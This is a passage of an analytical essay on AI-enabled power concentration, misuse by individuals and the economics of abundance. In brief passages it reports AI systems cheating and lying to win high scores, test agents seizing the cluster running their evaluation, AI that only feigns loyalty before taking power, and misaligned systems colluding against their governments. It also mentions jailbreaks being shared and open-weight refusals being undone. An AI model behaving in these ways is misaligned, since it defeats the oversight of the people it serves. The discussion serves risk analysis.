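The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

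Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger 15 minutes of their attention, which few voters would do for a political campaign. Experienced politicians or trusted friends might also be more persuasive than debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is.

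The number of conversations therefore matters as well as the persuader's skill. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes would take about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 1,300 people working full time for a year. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers received, this would cost about £330 million. A rich campaign could perhaps afford that, but it would have to recruit 1,300 people willing to make its case, and any of them could quit or talk to the press. A campaign using AI would not need to recruit them and would avoid most of the cost.

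Because the effects fade, persuasion probably works best for someone who can repeat the conversation. A campaign may reach a voter once, while the owner of a popular chatbot reaches the same person every week. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that suppliers of AI could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Even if all campaigns have equal access to the same few models, the companies that control those models can favour one side. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, and people might be better informed if the claims were mostly true.

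### Cases so far

People have already used control of AI, or tried to gain it, for purposes that others found alarming, but none of these cases came close to a seizure of power.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. This one edit changed what Grok told a great many people at once, though it is unknown whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Users noticed quickly because the edit was so clumsy. They would have had much more trouble noticing if the chatbot had merely left out one side's best argument.

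AI companies sometimes ask the public how their models should behave. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies remain free to ignore such advice.

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a computer system that gathers data about residents and picks out people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app and reported in 2019 that the system could flag people for using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. This is the clearest of these cases of a state using such technology for repression, although the system mostly matched records and was primitive compared with the AI of 2026. It made the state's repression more effective, but the state still needed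 a large police force because officers had to visit and question the people the system picked out.

In early 2026, the American Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

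A company can evidently refuse a government, much as an officer can refuse an order, but the government could punish the refusal or look for another supplier. Anthropic's dispute with the department is not evidence that anyone there was planning to abuse the technology. People who are glad that Anthropic refused may be less glad to have a private company decide what an elected government may do. Amodei seems to share some of this discomfort. In a CBS interview quoted by Obsolete, he worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and prefers some form of joint oversight by several democracies.

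### How likely is an extreme outcome?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

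The 23% figure applies only if both assumptions hold. For someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of that, the overall probability is about 9% (0.4 × 23%), plus whatever chance they see of the same outcome if either assumption fails.

Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk.

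nonplus ranks company heads lower mainly because they have to get past their own governments, which can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. A president starts with legal authority over soldiers and police, so c is lower and p is higher. An autocrat has often removed most domestic opponents already, and doesn't need a coup at all. An alliance between a president and a company is dangerous because each partner has what the other lacks. The company supplies AI that the government can't build, and the government stops being the obstacle that would otherwise hold the company back.

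These figures are one person's judgements, put through a simple model whose inputs are also judgements, and the author gives wide ranges. Small disagreements about the inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose a route to power requires four steps. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole route has a 24% chance. At 60% per step the chance is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much on every step.

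*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction do not come from any validated model and may be no more than guesses, so policymakers should not give them as much weight as other forecasts. The same objection applies to a forecast that a couple of dozen people will control the future, because nothing like that has happened before and nobody can check how good anyone is at predicting it. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is. The reasons for ranking heads of government above company heads are more useful, because readers can examine them without trusting the numbers.

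Other researchers rank the dangers differently. Hadshar says in *New 80k problem profile* that among those who fear a deliberate seizure, some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Some people worry more about economic forces that would empower a few without anyone intending it. They also disagree about how small the ruling group must be to count as part of the problem. Some would include unchecked rule by hundreds or thousands of people, which a limit of 25 excludes.

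### What could stop an attempt

Governments are the strongest restraint on AI companies. They can send in the police, cut off a company's electricity or take over its data centres, and they have a strong reason to act before a company becomes more powerful than they are. Rival companies are also a restraint, because a company plotting to seize power cannot count on superior weapons or undetectable hacking if its competitors have nearly the same technology.

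Neither restraint works as well against a head of government, who may control the agencies that would have to intervene. Foreign rivals could still prevent such a leader from dominating the world. Hadshar notes that no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's economic output. Taking over even the largest state would therefore leave most of the world outside the leader's control, unless AI gave that state an extraordinary advantage. But foreign powers would have less reason to rescue the leader's own citizens, and most have tolerated dictatorships elsewhere.

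The AI itself might not obey. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He cites an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

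Leaders who shared this distrust would hesitate to hand an army to AI, but others might go ahead. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed with AI that only appeared loyal, and that the AI could then take power from the new ruler. Rivalry between countries might not prevent this. Cotra suggests that if the American and Chinese armed forces both depended on badly misaligned AI, the two sets of systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. The 23% estimate excludes this problem because it is based on the assumption that AI does what its controllers intend.

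Coups in stable democracies have been rare, which is another reason for doubt. If they are rare because a plotter needs the help of thousands of people who would refuse, AI could remove that cause, and the historical record would be a poor guide to the future. But citizens and officials in these countries also tend to believe in elections, and their leaders can usually expect a safe and comfortable life after office. AI would not obviously change either of these. Both keep B high in the inequality, and a leader with a high B needs a very good chance of success before the gamble is worth taking.

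The record is also reassuring only for people in such countries. Hadshar counts over two billion people in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. A ruler who holds power without fair elections does not need a coup, and could use obedient AI to keep that power permanently.

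## Harmful use by people who only have access

Someone with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription could not use it to seize a country, because the army and the police can use AI too. Causing destruction takes much less power. Amodei fears that the most powerful actors will seize power, since doing so requires overcoming everyone else. He fears destruction from small actors, because they are far more numerous and need only a kind of harm that is easier to cause than to prevent.

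Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if several people had access to an AI that surpassed humans at every kind of intellectual work, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest of humanity. Succeeding would be hard if everyone else had the same AI and some had far more computing power. But having the same AI would not necessarily protect people from someone who only wanted to kill them.

### Ability and the wish to do harm

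Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large operations. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, which would put "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals. He remarked that we are lucky Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

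Amodei generalises this remark, arguing that killing on a huge scale requires both ability and motive, and that few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a lot of self-discipline and a great deal to lose. One exception is Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, even though one of its members had studied virology at university.

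AI could let people do things they haven't been trained to do. Amodei worries less about a model that provides facts than about one that guides an ordinary person through a long process and helps whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does with a faulty computer.

One objection is that many known terrorists have been fairly well educated, which suggests that ability and motive go together. Amodei replies that we should expect this if only capable people can succeed. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of 10 million have the skills for a biological attack, and that one in 10,000 of them wants to carry one out, compared with one in 1,000 of everybody else. Then one person has both the skill and the wish, and 9,990 have only the wish. Every successful attacker would be highly trained, even though trained people are ten times less likely to want an attack. If AI supplied the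 missing skill, the number of people with both would rise from one to nearly 10,000. These numbers are invented and surely far too high, but they illustrate how many people could lack only the skill, even if very few have both today.

It is uncertain how many of these people would choose biology. Amodei notes that mass murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. So a new means of killing could exist for years before anyone used it, and then several people could copy the first person who did.

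### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

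Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first changes in fundamental ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The world is vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, because countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and because people's motives vary so much. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

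A technology can be a black ball without being both very easy to use and very destructive. Bostrom considers a project that takes five moderately skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the result were one small nuclear bomb, but if it were a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Threats of punishment do little against such people, because someone who already expects to die in the attack has little left to lose.

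Reducing the number of people with such motives helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of attackers to 5,000 through better mental health care would prevent devastation only if the number needed were between 5,000 and 10,000. The chance of that is about 7.5% if the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

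Bostrom's more general remedy is policing that can stop nearly every attack while someone is still preparing it. At the extreme, everyone would wear a camera and microphone around the neck, and AI would alert officials to anything suspicious. He grants that intensive surveillance could have very serious drawbacks, but his paper mostly leaves them aside. One is that whoever ran the system would have enormous power over everyone else, which could make misuse by that small group much easier.

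Bostrom considers it an open question whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. No one has proved that AI will make any particular weapon easy to build, either. But the number of people who could do serious harm matters even if no technology ever threatens civilisation.

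### How the number of able people changes the risk

If n people are able to attempt some grave harm, and each has a chance q of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one copy of a model finds a software flaw. The table assumes that q is 1 in 10,000 and that 5% of attempts succeed. The last column also assumes that safeguards stop nine in ten attempts early.

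| People able to try | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success | The same with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% | 39% | 4.9% |

With 1,000 able people there is about a 10% chance of an attempt each year, and with 100,000 an attempt is almost certain, even though no individual has become more dangerous. Attempts can fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did. In the table, a year with ten expected attempts is still more likely than not to pass without a successful one.

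If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, 100,000 able people pose the same risk as 10,000 would without safeguards. This is a large improvement, but if AI keeps increasing the number of able people, the safeguards have to keep improving to hold the risk steady. The risk also accumulates, so a 4.9% chance each year becomes a 39% chance over ten years.

All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how many people would attempt mass murder if they could, and a q of 1 in 10 million would make every risk in the table about a thousand times smaller, or at least a hundred times smaller for the largest ones. q also probably would not stay the same as n grew. If Amodei is right that highly trained people are unusually unlikely to want an attack, the people who gain the ability from AI will be more dangerous on average than those who already had it. However, a failed first attempt might lead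 governments to tighten security and make later attempts harder.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which they may not be. If attackers copy each other, there will be more quiet years and more years with several attacks. Safeguards can also fail for many attackers at once. Someone who finds a reliable way past a model's restrictions can tell thousands of others, and refusals trained into an open-weight model are often easy to undo.

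Amodei says that Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons and uses a separate filter to block dangerous answers if the training fails. The filter makes up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. No law requires companies to keep such filters, so he fears that they will drop them to save money, even though all of them would be safer if every company kept its filter.

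Other safeguards don't involve AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers order. The US federal government did not require these checks when Amodei wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

### How much AI has helped in tests

Researchers can test whether AI gives untrained people dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,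 without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. People with AI did somewhat better on the single task of growing cells, which 68.8% of them completed compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far.

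So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is decent evidence against a huge benefit from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

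Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and AI users became less confident over time that the models were helping them. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide from the police, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they could work only four hours a day and had only four hours of training in how to use AI, which made it harder. The models they used are also old now. The length of the software tasks that AI can finish has since doubled about four times, although that doesn't measure how much better AI has become at guiding someone through laboratory work.

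On-screen tests have produced very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so more skilled users could have gained even more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

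Earlier studies suggest that AI has become more useful for planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two studies from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant benefit. A later trial found that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

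Both kinds of result can be true if AI can already supply much of the knowledge but not the manual skill. That weakens Joy's fear that knowledge alone would be enough, at least for now. A big improvement in laboratory success also wouldn't raise the chance of an outbreak by the same amount, because people still have to want an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid arrest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

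Experts may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can recognise a wrong answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that AI agents let more people use specialised biology software and let experts test far more designs. If experts benefit most, the number of dangerous people grows slowly, but each could do more harm.

### Fraud, extortion and cheating

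Most people who misuse AI want money or an easier life, and AI can make misuse more profitable without giving them any new ability. Suppose a swindler has a long online conversation with each target, and one target in 1,000 loses £500. The average conversation then brings in 50p. If a human accomplice costs £1 per conversation, the scheme loses money. If AI costs 5p, it makes 45p per target, or £450,000 from a million targets. The swindle is no more convincing than before, and pays only because c, the cost of the attempt, has fallen. The risk of prison makes the scheme less attractive, but AI can also lower that risk by replacing accomplices who might go to the police.

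Ordinary motives are far more common than apocalyptic ones, so the harm can add up even if each offence is small. Bostrom considers an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but would devastate civilisation if half the world did it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Cheating with AI is far less destructive, but its harm also adds up when many people do it, as in a school where most pupils cheat or a court full of forged evidence.

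People may also find it easier to cheat through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves, and about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%, presumably because it was easier to cheat without having to tell the machine to lie.

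In other experiments, people wrote instructions for either a human helper or an AI model. The AI models were much more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully, so they restrained cheating less than a reluctant human helper would. Warnings built into the models reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and a specific ban on the dishonest act worked better than a general appeal to ethics. But the sums were small and no identifiable person lost anything. People who would misreport a die roll for a small sum might still refuse to defraud a pensioner, and newer models might refuse dishonest instructions more often.

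Companies have also caught criminals using their models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, sometimes demanding ransoms of more than $500,000. Another sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and apparently could not have made it without Claude. The second case is small but closely fits Amodei's argument, because AI supplied a skill the offender lacked.

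In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude's reports also included false successes, so the group had to check its work.

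These spies were probably skilled already, so AI mainly saved them labour. They were also using Anthropic's service, so the company could detect them and close their accounts. It could not have done either if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Amodei expects AI to become the main means of carrying out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found that most offenders were using AI to speed up familiar schemes and were not gaining new abilities from it. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

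Such reports establish that people with nothing more than access have used AI for serious crimes, which the laboratory studies could not do. The reports can't show how common misuse is, because companies see only what happens on their own services, catch only some of the misuse there, and choose which cases to publish.

### Attack, defence and time to adapt

The potential victims of these crimes can use AI too, and may get it first, as the companies Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing did. An AI that finds a flaw in a widely used program is as useful to the program's maintainers as to a thief. Once the maintainers fix the flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it, and the thief has to look for another.

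An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to protect everything. If a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one is breached is 63%, assuming that they fail independently. Many organisations are also slow to install updates. A hospital may not be able to switch off a scanner to update it, or the supplier that would provide the update may no longer exist.

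Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and give it to huge numbers of people. Much of the damage would happen before they finished. Better air filters and faster vaccine production would help, but he expects prevention to remain the main protection for some time. For cyberattacks, he sees at least some hope that well-funded defenders could keep up or even get ahead.

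In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling who develops and receives AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge societies to reduce the harm a capability does once a given number of people have it. In the table of risks above, that means lowering the share of attempts that succeed, or the damage a successful attempt does, instead of the number of people able to try.

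Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one. Restrictions based on cost or computing power will therefore fail sooner or later, because they would eventually have to cover ordinary laptops.

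Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For instance, a government could help power companies improve their security, or stockpile masks and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. It could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread, or by predicting the ability before any model has it.

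A buffer can be too short for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking. If a hospital needed a year to replace its vulnerable software and started when the closed model came out, attackers with an open-weight model would have five to eight months to exploit the flaws. Attackers who could get past the closed model's safeguards would not have to wait. Toner accepts that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, particularly if several new threats arrive at once.

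Trying to stop the spread permanently has its own drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI can be misused but points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

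In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known disease-causing organisms, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests the difficulty of laboratory work has provided some extra time. AI that watches a beginner's hands through a camera and corrects mistakes, or laboratories where robots do the work, could quickly use up that time.

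## What stays scarce when goods are plentiful

A swindler who uses AI to steal from pensioners might stop if food, housing and medicine cost almost nothing. Abundance would probably weaken the motive for many such crimes. It would do less to deter someone who wants to be president, because a country has only one president however rich it becomes.

### Three senses of abundance

People who predict abundance may mean that goods will be cheap to make, that everyone will be able to afford them, or that everyone will have a right to them. Suppose a factory can make a pill for a penny. Many patients can't afford it if the only company allowed to sell it charges £100, but nearly all of them can if competition brings the price down to two pence. They have a right to the pill only if the law entitles them to it and a court will enforce that law against anyone who withholds it.

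Abundance, as defined here, means that people can afford the goods, not that they have a right to them. A prisoner may have a right to medicine but no money to buy any. A dictator's favourite may be able to buy whatever he likes but have no right to it, so he can lose access if the dictator turns against him.

Cheap production doesn't always lead to abundance either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people want three things: a good that automated factories make, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that they can consume or use in the factories. As the factories improve, they need less of the resource to make each unit. Song calls the automated good abundant only if meeting everyone's demand for it uses almost none of the resource. A very low price doesn't guarantee this, because people may respond by buying far more.

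Suppose there are 100 units of the resource. People spend 60 units on automated goods and consume the other 40 directly. If they value land as much as this direct consumption, they also pay 40 in rent. The price of automated goods then falls to a tenth of what it was.

| How much more of the automated good people buy | Spending on it | Total rent for land |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 30 | 70 |
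| 10 times as much | 60 | 40 |
| 15 times as much | 90 | 10 |

Cheaper goods can make land either more or less expensive. If people soon have all the automated goods they want, they use the money they save to compete for land, and its price rises.

All of Song's numbers come from simulations. Song used AI extensively to derive the results and says a person still has to do a final check of the proofs. The table depends only on adding up what everybody spends, so it is more likely to be right than the paper's harder results.

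The model also assumes competition between producers. Song acknowledges that a company with market power could keep prices high even if production cost almost nothing, as the seller of the pill did.

Cheap production makes rights easier to fund. A government that guarantees ten million people goods costing £5,000 per person each year must spend £50 billion a year. If the cost falls to a hundredth of that, it needs only £500 million. But a later government could cancel the cheap guarantee just as easily as the expensive one.

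### What more output cannot give everyone

Some things stay scarce however much an economy produces.

| What people want | Why more output does not give it to everyone | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| First place in a ranking | Each ranking has only one | More rankings |
| Public office | A few people hold posts with power over many | Short terms and local government |
| The final say over shared rules | People who disagree cannot all have it | Voting, and leaving private matters to each person |
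| The best locations | Only one site has the best view of the bay | Better transport and new towns |
| Other people's attention | Someone has to give every minute that another person receives | AI companions, for people who accept them |
| Security against rivals | Weapons that protect one side threaten the other | Treaties and purely defensive technology |

More output can still provide some security. A bomb shelter, for example, protects the people inside without threatening anyone else. But two hostile countries that both double their armies spend a lot of money without becoming safer.

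In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy, whose output can keep growing, from a positional economy of things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that get worse as more people use them. When everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Similarly, if employers hire the applicants with the most education, a degree helps less once every applicant has one.

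A positional good, as defined here, is one whose value depends on having more of it, or a better one, than others have. Hirsch's category is broader. His positional economy includes a quiet beach because crowds spoil it, even though a swimmer who enjoys the quiet may not care whether somebody else has a better beach.

Energy and computing power are different, because companies can build more power stations and chips. Song finds that even a fixed stock of chips may stop being valuable. In one simulation, chips do more useful work each year while demand stays the same, and the rent their owners can charge falls almost to zero. In another, the work the chips can do has a hard limit, demand keeps reaching it, and the rent rises by about a third. Rising rental prices for AI chips in 2026 suggest the real market is closer to the second simulation for now.

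In a contest, the value of computing power can still depend on having more of it than a rival, as it did for the two campaigns that used AI to talk with voters. Making chips cheaper for both sides would not end their competition.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more optimistic about physical limits. They start from the physicist David Deutsch's idea that resources are finite only because people lack knowledge, and infer that enough AI could make energy and matter effectively abundant. This is a premise of their argument that they do not test. Even if it is true, two people with opposite views still could not both have the final say over the same law.

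Higher incomes for everyone would not change who gets the best site. Suppose three people want the only house overlooking a bay, and each will pay up to a fifth of their income for it. If all three incomes doubled, the same person would still be the highest bidder.

| | Income now | Highest bid now | Income after growth | Highest bid after growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £200,000 | £40,000 | £20 million | £4 million |
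| Ben | £150,000 | £30,000 | £15 million | £3 million |
| Cara | £50,000 | £10,000 | £5 million | £1 million |

Ana gets the house for slightly more than £30,000 before growth and slightly more than £3 million after it, about 15% of her income each time. Growth makes Ben a hundred times richer too, and he benefits a lot because he can buy a far better house than before. But to get this house, he would still have to overtake Ana in income or want it much more than she does.

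Song proves a more general version of this for land that people can divide. In the model, the share of land each person gets to use is a weighted average of their share of spending power and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, someone who has 1% of the spending power and owns 3% of the land gets to use 2% of it. Multiplying everyone's spending power by a hundred doesn't change that share.

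Dividing land equally does not always make land use more equal. If the people who own the most land have the least money, their land makes up for their low spending power, and taking some of it away can leave them using less land than everyone else. In one simulation, equal ownership reduces the Gini coefficient for land use from 0.23 to 0.12 when the rich initially own most of the land, but raises it from 0 to 0.12 when the poor initially own most of it.

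### How much people care about relative position

The scarcity of first places matters little unless people care about being ahead of others. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He thought that growth could soon satisfy the absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

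Keynes nevertheless expected a happy outcome. He predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. Some people would keep chasing wealth, but everyone else would stop admiring them and come to see the love of money for its own sake as close to a mental illness. His prediction assumed that there would be no important wars, so it left out the rivalry for security.

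People have not cut their work to fifteen hours a week, and relative needs may not be the only reason. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) offered people in a German survey working weeks of 35 or 38 hours, to keep the options realistic.

The best-known attempt to measure relative needs is *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. They asked people at an American university whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead. Only about 20% made the equivalent choice for holidays, preferring one week when others had none to two weeks when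 others had four.

Alpizar and colleagues also tried to measure how much relative income matters to people. They asked 325 Costa Rican students to choose between pairs of societies for an imaginary grandchild. In one society, the grandchild always received 300,000 colones a month, while the average was 360,000. In the alternatives, the grandchild had a better relative position but usually a lower income, so the choices showed how much income each student would give up for relative position. On average, about 45% of the benefit of a small rise in income came from moving up relative to others, or 40% using a different formula.

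The students varied widely around that average. For 44% of them, relative position accounted for less than a tenth of the benefit, while 31% put it first in every choice. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some of these students were following a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status.

The German survey had 1,552 respondents and found less concern with relative income. Respondents chose between earning €3,000 a month when others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 when others earned €6,000, and 32.8% chose the lower income that put them ahead. This result isn't directly comparable with the 48% from 1998. Germans had to give up only a quarter of the higher income instead of half, which should have made being ahead more attractive, but they could also say that they had no preference. Their child's IQ was the only item for which more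 people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. For working hours, about half preferred more free time even if others had even more.

People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, which suggests that the question measures a real concern with rank. This concern also depends on the good. In a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, quoted in *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the goods for which people cared least about being better off than others. Abundance could therefore satisfy some very important wants even if it left the desire for rank unmet.

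Hypothetical choices cannot show what people would give up in real life, where a smaller salary means a smaller home. They also don't separate people's motives. A respondent may want a high relative income to outbid others for a house in a good area, even when told that prices are the same. Someone who would like to earn more than their colleagues may not want to give them orders, let alone use force. The surveys provide some evidence that people care about rank but hardly any about how many would misuse AI to get it.

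Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Choosing Your Pond*, studied 1,080 American medical students choosing where to train as doctors. Because incomes vary from place to place, the students were also choosing how their income would compare with their neighbours'. The results suggested that relative income mattered to them, though differently for single students and those with partners. By contrast, *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income, not relative income.

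### Can people compete in separate rankings?

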